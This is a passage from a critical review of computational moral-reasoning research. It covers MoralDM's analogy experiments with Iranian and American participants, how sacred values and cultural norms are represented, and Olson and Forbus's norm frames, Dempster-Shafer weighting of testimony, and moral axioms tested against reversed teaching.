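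The versions with both changes fit the prediction less well. Expensive clothes should have blocked the analogy in any sport, yet 82% of Iranians still wanted the ping-pong champion to lose, compared with 65% for the wrestler. Dehghani suspects that the ping-pong version reminded people of other Iranian stories that praise sacrifice, including one about a running match. Among those who chose sacrifice, 31% named another story in this version, compared with 12% when only the surface had changed. He offered this explanation after seeing the result, however. He then chose the farmer's story for the third experiment because it has one dominant form, which Iranian children read in their third-grade schoolbook. In that experiment, changing both surface and structure lowered the share to 47%.

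Iranians recalled the stories far more often than people recall stories in the laboratory. Depending on the version, 43–66% named Pourya Vali, 77–93% Hossein Fahmideh and 87–98% the farmer. In the laboratory experiment that MAC/FAC simulated, only 12% recalled an earlier story when only the plot was similar. Dehghani attributes the difference to the importance of the Iranian stories and how often people hear them.

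### Whether the stories explain the answers

Dehghani and his colleagues conclude from the first two experiments that access to stories with a similar structure is "the differentiating factor" between the versions and between the two groups. They make this strong claim in both the conference paper and a companion paper, *Analogy and moral decision making* (2009).

The best support comes from the similarities and differences that the Iranians listed. Among those who listed structural similarities to Pourya Vali, 92% chose sacrifice, compared with 29% of those who listed structural differences. The figures were 62% and 14% for Hossein Fahmideh, and 80% and 42% for the farmer. Even people who rejected sacrifice mostly referred to the story. They may have compared the two situations and decided that the story didn't apply. But participants listed the similarities and differences after making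 their choice, so they may have looked for ones that justified it.

Comparing the choices of people who recalled a story with those of people who didn't would be a more direct test. The dissertation doesn't make this comparison, but its tables allow a rough one for Pourya Vali, whom nearly half of the Iranians did not name. When only the surface had changed, about 83% of those who named him and about 82% of the others chose sacrifice. The shares were about 64% and 66% when only the structure had changed, and about 82% in each group when both had changed. The only sizable gap was in the version with a changed sacred value, where the shares were about 77% and 61%.

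Expensive clothes made the wrestler's sacrifice less popular by about the same amount whether or not people thought of Pourya Vali. Dehghani could reply that some of the people who didn't mention him had a different story about sacrifice in mind, or used this one without being able to name it. Both are possible, but then we can't tell from the data whether people were drawing an analogy to a story or applying a general belief in sacrifice.

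The structural changes also make sacrifice a worse idea. A wedding is a better reason to lose a match than expensive clothes, and a boy has less reason to die if other units can stop the convoy. People could see this without knowing any story. The American participants were meant to rule out this explanation, but the first two experiments had only about 12 of them per version. In the Vali dilemma, almost no American chose sacrifice in any version, so the rate could hardly fall.

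In the Fahmideh dilemma, the American share had room to fall, and it dropped from 33% to 17% when the structure changed. The Iranian share fell by a similar amount, from 50% to 32%. The American drop would have been statistically significant with 90 Americans per version. Dehghani calculated that even with equal samples, the Americans would have been unlikely to show *all* of the differences found among Iranians, but that is a much stricter condition than showing the one difference that matters most here.

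The farmer story gives better evidence. The Iranian share fell by 36 percentage points from the version with only the surface changed to the version with both changes, while the American share hardly moved. Most Iranians recalled the story in every version, so it is hard to compare those who recalled it with those who didn't.

The texts in Dehghani's appendix raise a further problem, because only two of the four English versions of the Fahmideh dilemma mention that other units could help, while all four Farsi versions do. If the Iranians read the printed texts, the drop from 50% to 32% cannot be due to the commander's help. The Farsi version with only the surface changed is also nearly identical to the one with both changes, which would explain their close results without any appeal to other stories.

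The answer options also differed. In the Fahmideh dilemma, Iranians chose between informing the commander and sacrificing the boy's life to stop the convoy, while Americans chose between "Run away" and "Sacrifice his own life". In the farmer dilemma, the Farsi options were to go to the station or to risk his life and alert the driver. The appendix lists the English options as the same two Americans had in the Fahmideh dilemma, but the main text describes them as running to the station or risking his life. Risking one's life to warn a driver is more attractive than simply dying, so the wording may explain part of the gap between the groups.

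Iranians and Americans who read identical wording still differ in much more than the stories they know. Dehghani suggests that the Americans who wanted the champion to win may have treated the rules of sport as a sacred value. The Iranians may have valued sacrifice for reasons unrelated to these stories, and his separate survey of 270 Iranians also suggests this. A culture that values sacrifice will probably tell stories about it, so the stories could be a product of the norm rather than the way people learn it.

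### The stories in MoralDM

Dehghani then put the three original stories into MoralDM's case library and had the program decide the eleven dilemmas. Tomai (2009) reports in *A Pragmatic Approach to Computational Narrative Understanding* that EA NLU's encodings averaged 109 facts each.

These encodings had to include the agent's intention, which the convoy dilemma didn't need. A farmer who stands on a railway track to save the passengers is much more admirable than one who does it for fame and money. Every dilemma was also similar enough to its original story to pass MoralDM's similarity threshold, so the threshold could not separate the dilemmas.

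EA NLU records what a person would intend by choosing each option. In the story of Pourya Vali, the central statements look like this, with shortened names:

```
(implies (chosenItem choice1 lose1)
         (intends PouryaVali outcome1))

(implies (and (intends PouryaVali makeHappy1)
              (intends PouryaVali outcome1))
         (hasHighMoralValue outcome1))
```

Here `outcome1` means that Vali risks his status and helps the young wrestler buy a house, while `makeHappy1` means that he makes the mother happy. The first statement describes what Vali intends if he chooses to lose. The second gives this intention high moral value.

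The program handles the ping-pong dilemma in three steps:

1. SME matches the dilemma to the story of Pourya Vali and infers that the champion should lose.
2. It also infers that his intention would have high moral value, as Vali's did.
3. Hand-written rules check the second inference. Helping someone get married passes, so MoralDM accepts the analogy and chooses sacrifice.

If the opponent's mother wants expensive clothes, the intention fails the check and MoralDM rejects the analogy. It then uses its first-principles module, which has no special rules for these stories and selects the option that benefits the agent most.

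"Benefit" means something different here than in the convoy dilemma, where MoralDM added up the effects on everyone. If it had done the same for the farmer, a trainload of passengers would presumably have outweighed one man's life, and the rules would have recommended sacrifice even without a story. The first-principles module also recommended self-interest in the dilemmas where MoralDM accepted the analogy. Since the program normally follows its rules when the two modules disagree, these results probably depended on Dehghani's exception for very close analogs.

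Much of the program's ability to tell the versions apart comes from the hand-written check. In the printed rules, an intention can have moral value if the agent risks or gives up his life, or if he helps a young person with an event that honours that person, which apparently covers the wedding. The option must not be less likely to succeed than the alternative, which excludes the boy's sacrifice when his commander can get help. Finally, the program must not be able to infer that the choice hurts Muslims, which excludes the case of the Serbian boy who would stop the Bosnian convoy.

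None of the three stories states that last condition, so a programmer had to add it. It also fits Hossein Fahmideh's story badly, because he attacked the Iraqi army and most Iraqis are Muslims. If the knowledge base contained that fact and connected it to the tanks, the rule could reject the act that the story praises.

### How well the program matched people

Dehghani writes that MoralDM matched the Iranian results. Tomai is more specific: its choices in all eleven dilemmas matched those of the participants who recalled the original story. The next table compares the program's choices, as both dissertations describe them, with the approximate share of those participants who chose sacrifice:

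| What changed | MoralDM's choice | Vali | Fahmideh | Farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sacrifice | 83% | 51% | 88% |
| Structure | Self-interest | 64% | 37% | 57% |
| Both | Self-interest | 82% | 45% | 47% |
| Sacred value | Self-interest | 77% | 32% | – |

MoralDM matched seven of the eleven results, if a match means agreeing with the majority. It missed three versions of the Vali dilemma and one of the farmer's, because most participants given those versions still chose sacrifice after the structure had changed. A program that always chose sacrifice would also have matched seven results.

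Dehghani may instead have meant that the program reproduced the differences between versions. This is a more sensible aim, since his hypothesis concerns whether a change weakens the analogy, not which option wins a majority. By that standard, MoralDM correctly separated the versions with only a surface change from those with only a structural change. But it also separated the version in which the ping-pong champion's opponent wants to marry from the one in which the opponent's mother wants clothes, even though Iranians treated those two almost identically.

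To model the Americans, Dehghani removed the three stories. With no analogies available, MoralDM chose self-interest every time, which agrees with the American majority in all eleven dilemmas. But this treats Americans as people who look after themselves unless an Iranian story guides them. If they opposed losing on purpose because it breaks the rules of sport, the program reached their answer for the wrong reason. The program also can't represent how divided they were about the farmer, since almost half chose sacrifice in two of the three versions.

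MoralDM compared each dilemma directly with a library of three stories, and each dilemma had been written to resemble one of them, so the simulation also didn't test how people find a story in memory. Because all three heroes chose sacrifice, the program never had to handle conflicting lessons. A fuller library would presumably include some, perhaps from stories about people who were wise to avoid danger or foolish to give too much away.

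Researchers partly decide which stories belong in the library. Dehghani began with stories that Iranians named, which is better than choosing from his own memory, but he doesn't report how often they named each one. He left out religious stories, although he describes religious texts as a major source of moral stories. He also excluded political stories, but this did not remove politics from the library. Dehghani and colleagues note that the Iranian media publicise Hossein Fahmideh heavily and that his picture is on a banknote. A story's popularity may therefore partly reflect what schools and the media choose to repeat, and it doesn't show that everyone in the country accepts its lesson.

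Dehghani planned to run the study in reverse, giving Iranians dilemmas based on well-known American stories, such as the one about George Washington being unable to tell a lie. If Americans then distinguished between versions of a dilemma and Iranians did not, a general Iranian regard for sacrifice could not explain the result. The researchers would still need equally large groups, equivalent wording in both languages, and structural changes that don't make honesty seem a worse choice to people who have never heard the story.

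## Norms that differ between and within cultures

MoralDM's knowledge base records the special status of human life in a single line, `(SacredValue Person Dying)`. Dehghani modeled different groups by adding or deleting such lines, or by changing the stories in the case library. This works for one group at a time, but such a line leaves out much of how one group's norms differ from another's.

### What a sacred-value fact leaves out

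The line doesn't specify who holds the value. Suppose a county board has to decide whether to fell part of a forest, and nature is sacred to its Menominee members but not to its European American members. The list either contains forests or it doesn't, so the program must treat the forest as sacred to everyone or to nobody, and can't represent the board's disagreement. A programmer could add the holder to the fact, as in `(SacredValue Menominee Forest Deforestation)`, but every rule that uses the list would then have to specify whose values count.

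Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, describe the Gahuku-Gama, a small society in New Guinea that Read studied in the 1950s. Their norms mostly concern particular relationships. For example, brothers should not quarrel, and a man should fence his wife's garden. They have no general rule against killing, because killing a member of a rival clan can be a duty. Moral judgments can also depend on who is acting. Students at a university in Delhi considered a case in which someone could push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. They accepted the push more readily from a member of the warrior caste than from a member of the priestly or scholarly caste.

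A third omission is how much weight a norm carries against other obligations. In a study by Miller that Sachdeva and colleagues review, a man can get to his best friend's wedding with the rings only if he steals a train ticket from a stranger's coat. 91% of the Indian adults and 46% of the Americans said that he should steal it, though the Indians were no less likely to say that stealing is wrong in general. A list that records only whether a group condemns stealing would therefore have the same entry for both groups, even though the norm gives way to friendship much more easily among the Indians.

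### Whose majority

In the MoralDM experiments, the majority's answer counts as correct. For Americans, the correct answer to the wedding dilemma is therefore not to take the ticket, and a program that gave this answer would get full marks even though nearly half of the American participants disagreed. It would get the same mark for matching the 91% of Indians who said to take the ticket.

The split itself would be a better target. A program could predict that about half of Americans would steal the ticket, and researchers could measure how far off the prediction was. MoralDM returns one decision per dilemma, so it can't make such a prediction directly. A researcher could run it many times with different sacred values, in proportion to how many people hold each one, but would need survey data on every value and on which values people tend to hold together.

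The majority view also depends on how researchers define the group. Haidt, Koller and Dias asked people in Brazil and the United States about someone who cleans a bathroom with the national flag. In both countries, poorer participants considered this morally wrong and thought that others should stop it, while richer participants did not. A program with one list of values for Brazilians and another for Americans would miss this difference within each country.

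The majority's answer is still a reasonable first target for a psychological model, since a program that can't predict what most people say is unlikely to predict the finer pattern of their answers. It is much weaker as a moral standard. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the higher castes in India define morality in ways that legitimise their own position. Where that has happened, a survey could find that most people support a norm mainly because those who benefit from it taught it to everyone else.

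### Local knowledge and shared assumptions

A program can also fail to apply a norm because it lacks an ordinary local fact, as happened with MoralDM's rules in the dilemma about Israeli settlements. Similarly, many people in parts of India consider it immoral to marry within one's *gotra*, a group that descends from a common ancestor through an unbroken male line. To apply this norm, a program needs to have the bride's and groom's gotras as well as the norm itself. Otherwise it won't flag a marriage that breaks the norm, and users could easily mistake the lack of an objection for approval.

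A large general knowledge base fills some of these gaps, but people wrote its entries, and some that look purely factual have moral consequences. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) describes a program that uses NextKB, which builds on an open-source part of Cyc, the source of ResearchCyc as well. The program concludes that kicking a dog is wrong because it has a rule against harming agents and NextKB classifies dogs as agents.

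Few readers will object to that conclusion, but Jain monks try not to harm even microorganisms. Whether the program counts such harm depends on whether someone classified microorganisms as agents. Sachdeva and colleagues use the term "moral circle" for the set of beings that receive moral concern. In this program, whoever writes the classification scheme draws that circle, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral question.

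A knowledge base that separates moral norms from social ones makes a distinction that is natural in English but may not be in other languages. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, Hindi has no word that corresponds directly to "morality", and the closest translation means something more like societal norms.

Sachdeva and colleagues find the same kind of problem in psychology. They argue that researchers who look for universal moral principles tend to underestimate culture, because the search influences what they measure. Their main example is Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which ranks moral reasoning in stages, with reasoning from universal ethical principles at the top. When Snarey reviewed studies of 27 cultural groups, he found no reasoning at the highest level in any of the eight tribal or village societies. In another study, Buddhist monks in Ladakh scored lower than laypeople. Sachdeva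 and colleagues explain these results by saying that the theory reflects the urban populations on which Kohlberg based it. This is more plausible than the idea that villagers and monks reason less maturely, especially for the monks, because the theory handled their principles of nonviolence and cooperation poorly.

More recent research uses short, artificial dilemmas that call for quick judgments, such as the footbridge dilemma. These avoid some of Kohlberg's problems. But a dilemma about five strangers on a track can't show how people weigh kinship or religious duty, because it involves neither. Most of MoralDM's test dilemmas are of this kind.

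Evidence is mixed even on whether people in different cultures judge trolley dilemmas alike. Internet surveys with respondents from 120 countries found that people judge pushing a man off a footbridge to be worse than switching the trolley to a track where it kills one person. In surveys unpublished at the time, Sachdeva and Iliev found that several groups in India approved of both actions and did not distinguish between them. People who answer an international internet survey may resemble each other more than they resemble their compatriots, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

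If the Indian results hold up, changing MoralDM's list of sacred values would not be enough to model these participants. The program is less sensitive to quantity when an action targets the victim because of how it adjusts k, and it adjusts k the same way whatever the list contains. This fits the reviewers' claim that culture affects how people reason about their values as well as which values they hold. The reviewers suggest that the Indian participants may have thought first of the group to be saved, or followed a norm of sacrifice, much as Dehghani proposed for his Iranian participants.

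### Learning norms from what people say

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus, one of MoralDM's developers, have since built a richer representation called a norm frame. Olson and Forbus use the example of smoking indoors:

| Slot | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Someone smokes. |
| Context | The person is in a house. |
| Evaluation | Impermissible |
| Prevalence | How common the behavior is |

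Prevalence has its own slot, separate from evaluation, because people often do what they condemn. The 2023 experiment does not use this slot, and the version in Olson's thesis omits it.

The program keeps each speaker's norms in a separate compartment of the knowledge base, called a microtheory, so the frame has no slot for whoever holds the norm. Statements that would contradict each other within one microtheory can coexist in separate ones. Christian and Buddhist ethics can each have a microtheory, for example, and so could each member of the county board. To represent a group, the program creates a microtheory that draws on the members' microtheories.

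The program fills the frames from what people say, so a programmer doesn't have to decide what a group believes. In *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (2024), Olson and Forbus treat each statement as evidence about the group's norm, weighted by how likely the speaker is to be sincere in that situation. They propose that listeners estimate this likelihood from how often they themselves would say what they really think in the speaker's position. They acknowledge that a new program has no such experience to draw on. The method could also mislead people abroad, since a visitor who freely contradicts her boss at home would overestimate how sincere employees are in a place where nobody contradicts the boss.

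The program combines the evidence using Dempster-Shafer theory, which is related to probability theory but represents ignorance separately. Suppose the evidence gives a one-third chance that a speaker considers shoes obligatory. Ordinary probability theory would assign the other two-thirds to the claim that she doesn't, even if there is no evidence for it, whereas Dempster-Shafer theory allows the program to leave that portion unassigned.

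It does this by assigning weight, called mass, to sets of answers. Here the possible answers are that wearing shoes is obligatory, optional or impermissible. The statement "you don't have to wear shoes" rules out only the first, so its mass goes to the set containing the other two. Mass on the set of all three represents ignorance. A claim's *belief* is the mass that directly supports it, and its *plausibility* is all the mass compatible with it.

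The paper and the thesis share an example about an invented island people, the Flarps. Your friend Karli (Mary in the paper) whispers in the library that you don't have to wear shoes in public. She has no reason to lie, so her statement gets a reliability of 0.9. Later, a barista named Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, yells at a customer to put on shoes. He may only be trying to please the boss, so his statement gets 0.3. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses for every combination:

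| | Demarcus: obligatory (0.3) | Demarcus: uncommitted (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Karli: not obligatory (0.9)** | Contradiction: 0.27 | Not obligatory: 0.63 |
| **Karli: uncommitted (0.1)** | Obligatory: 0.03 | Uncommitted: 0.07 |

The rule discards the contradiction and divides the other masses by the remaining 0.73 so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.863 for "not obligatory", 0.041 for "obligatory" and 0.096 for ignorance. The degree of belief that shoes are not obligatory is therefore 0.863, and its plausibility is 0.863 + 0.096 = 0.959. The program accepts a norm if the midpoint of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.911, so the program concludes that the Flarps don't consider shoes obligatory.

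Changing what the program has heard shows how the theory separates ignorance from disagreement:

| Evidence | Belief in "not obligatory" | Plausibility | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Karli (0.9) against Demarcus (0.9) | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.5 |
| Karli (0.9) against Demarcus (0.3) | 0.863 | 0.959 | 0.911 |
| Karli alone (0.9) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |

With no evidence, the interval between belief and plausibility is as wide as possible. When two reliable speakers contradict each other, the interval is narrow, because there is plenty of evidence on both sides. The interval therefore distinguishes ignorance from disagreement, which a single probability of one half cannot do. But the program loses this distinction when it decides whether to accept the norm, because it uses the midpoint, which is 0.5 in both cases. To determine whether to ask more people or respect a disagreement,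 a program would have to use the whole interval.

Karli's statement alone is also enough to establish what all the Flarps believe, because the method treats one member's belief as the group's. Olson and Forbus recognise that this could produce prejudice, since the program attributes the norm to people who have given no testimony. They suggest requiring testimony from every member in question. One person can also sway the result by making many statements. Repeating the same piece of evidence has no effect, but each new statement counts. If Demarcus shouted the same thing on ten separate occasions, each with a reliability of 0.3, the mass for "obligatory" would rise to about 0.77, despite Karli's statement.

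The method gives minority opinions even less weight than a majority vote does. Suppose that 501 Flarps say shoes are not obligatory and 500 say they are, and that each statement has a reliability of 0.9, the value Olson uses in his experiment. The opposing statements largely cancel out, and the one extra speaker leaves a belief of about 0.91 in "not obligatory". The program accepts this as the norm of the Flarps, although they are almost evenly divided. Olson and Forbus require their method to be "non-dictatorial", but this means only that every opinion with some evidence behind it keeps some mass, which for the 500 dissenters is about 0.09 in total.

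This happens because Dempster's rule treats the speakers like thermometers, whose readings may differ even though there is only one temperature, whereas a divided population may have no single belief to measure. A simple count would have recorded the division, but Olson rejects counting because people don't always say what they think. A program could record the division and still allow for this by estimating each person's belief separately, then reporting how many people probably hold each view.

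The numbers also measure only how certain the program is that a group holds a norm, not how strongly the group holds it, so they still don't represent the difference between the Indian and American attitudes to the stolen ticket.

### When the group is wrong

A program that learns a group's norms accurately also learns the unjust ones. Olson gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and posted so much racist and misogynistic material that the company withdrew it within a day. His objection also applies to programs with decent teachers. Even if such a program learns that harming others is wrong, the same method would have taught it the opposite from malicious teachers. He concludes that its belief is true only by luck and so doesn't count as knowledge.

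This argument assumes that some norms are true regardless of what anyone believes, which a moral relativist would deny. The practical worry doesn't depend on that assumption, since hardly anyone would want a care robot to learn cruelty from whoever talks to it most. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* therefore recommends using the method to predict behavior and correct immoral beliefs, but warns against using it to guide a system's actions without explicit moral limits.

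Olson and Forbus supply such limits in the form of moral axioms, which are norms that no testimony can change. The 2023 program has five. It is impermissible to restrict someone's freedom, to act unfairly, to block access to resources or to harm an agent, and it is obligatory to help. In the example of the dog, the program applies them like this:

1. It sets up an imaginary situation containing a kick, someone who kicks and a dog.
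2. It infers from NextKB that the dog is an agent and that kicking an agent is a way of harming one.
3. Prohibitions pass down to more specific behavior, as in the calculus for conflicting norms, so it derives that kicking the dog is impermissible.
4. It adopts this evaluation even if everyone has told it that kicking dogs is good. It would follow the testimony only if it could derive no evaluation from the axioms.

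In the last step, the 2023 paper has the program check whether it can derive *any* evaluation, while the formal definition in the thesis checks only for the one in question. Suppose that a group considers kicking dogs obligatory. Under the thesis's definition, the program adopts the group's view because it can't derive "obligatory" from its axioms, while also evaluating kicking dogs as impermissible. The printed code probably has the same fault when someone asks whether kicking dogs is obligatory, but not when someone asks how to evaluate it.

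### A test with hostile teachers

Olson and Forbus tested the axioms with a questionnaire from developmental psychology. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had proposed that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. Children accept chewing gum in class if a teacher permits it, but they still think hitting someone is wrong even if a teacher allows it. The researchers collected 109 situations from earlier studies, 34 moral and 75 conventional, and taught the program the reverse of every norm. In this "Inverted World", people should hit each other and eat with their fingers. A good learner should reject the norm about hitting but adopt the one about eating with fingers.

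| | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral situations that fall under a prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Moral situations that fall under the duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Conventions of the Inverted World adopted | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The program with axioms rejected only one convention, talking back to a teacher, because it found a connection in NextKB between talking back and harm. The six moral failures have a more systematic cause, which is that obligations don't pass down to more specific behavior. The program can't infer "help this injured person" from "help others", so it doesn't reject the norm if someone teaches it not to help the injured. Olson and Forbus suggest more specific axioms, such as a duty to donate once a year, or a rule that detects when a failure to help restricts someone's freedom.

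The contrast between the two columns is less informative than it looks, because without axioms the program repeats what it has heard. Reversed teaching was therefore bound to give it zero on the moral situations and full marks on the conventions. The test also used the same pairs of behavior and context as the training, so the program could adopt a convention just by storing a statement and returning it. The researchers had added missing concepts to NextKB by hand, and where earlier studies disagreed on whether a situation was moral or conventional, they chose the label that fitted the axioms. The experiment is good evidence that the axioms can override testimony when the program has the necessary facts, but it provides little evidence of how often the program would have them in an unfamiliar situation.

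Olson concludes from three evaluations in his thesis that his system improves a program's social and moral competence. One tests how well it turns 105 English sentences into norm frames. Another uses artificial data to test whether SocialBot, the dialogue program that handles Karli's medical privacy, respects instructions that change over time. The third repeats the questionnaire with both normal and reversed teaching, and adds axioms against lying and breaking an agreement. The axioms need a lot of background knowledge, so Olson used 17 microtheories from NextKB and added 120 facts and 20 rules. One rule states that banishing someone because of a disability is discriminatory. Without it or something equivalent, the axiom against unfairness might not apply there.

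The questionnaire's answer key is also open to dispute across cultures. Sachdeva and colleagues describe the international support for Turiel's distinction as mixed. Children in Hong Kong and Korea rated moral violations as more serious than conventional ones, as the theory predicts. But Colombian children thought both kinds of rule depended equally on authority, and children in traditional Arab villages judged both kinds of violation to be wrong even when they were permitted. In the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, Shweder and his colleagues found no violations that people regarded as merely conventional. A program that correctly modeled the participants in Colombia, the Arab villages or Bhubaneswar would lose marks on the test.

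### Who chooses the axioms

Olson himself raises the objection that the morality of whoever writes the axioms overrides everyone else's. He replies that a short list of very abstract principles depends less on any particular society than thousands of specific judgments do. He also wants the writers to choose principles as if they didn't know their own place in society, which the philosopher John Rawls called working behind a veil of ignorance. Olson doubts that this fully answers the objection.

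None of the published axioms forbids disrespect or impurity, so unless the knowledge base connects cleaning a bathroom with the flag to harm or unfairness, the program will treat it as a matter of convention. Richer participants in Brazil and the United States took this view, but poorer ones disagreed. In another study that Sachdeva and colleagues review, Chinese children judged lies that benefited the group more favourably than hurtful ones, while Canadian children considered them equally wrong. The axiom against lying forbids both kinds of lie, which is closer to the Canadian children's judgment.

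Abstraction reduces such disagreements partly by moving them into the background knowledge. Shweder recorded a belief among Brahmins that eating chicken after a funeral is morally wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their program to reject this belief, but people who hold it accept the axiom against harm. If one of them had written the knowledge base, it would contain the fact that eating the chicken harms the soul, and the program would derive the prohibition from the axiom that was supposed to exclude it. The axioms can't settle whether eating the chicken harms a soul.

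The axioms could lead the program to reject a group's answer to the starvation dilemma. Suppose that the knowledge base counts rerouting the convoy as harming the 100 people who die as a result, but doesn't count inaction as harming anyone. The axiom against harm then forbids rerouting. The duty to help can't oppose it, because that duty doesn't pass down to this particular way of helping. The program would therefore detect no conflict and would leave the convoy on its route, however many people were in the second camp. Most of the Iranians who held life sacred chose to reroute, and the program would reject their answer in the same way that it rejects the teachings of the Inverted World.

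Olson and Forbus expect some contradictions to emerge and regard them as useful because they identify real dilemmas. For example, a surgeon's duty to cure a patient can imply a duty to cut, which contradicts the axiom against harm. In his thesis, Olson considers a weaker role for the axioms, in which they generate reasons for and against an action and a person makes the final judgment. This would bring his system closer to Truth-Teller, which also lists reasons and leaves the decision to its reader. If the program reported both the axiom and the group's norm, the person deciding would at least see that they conflict.
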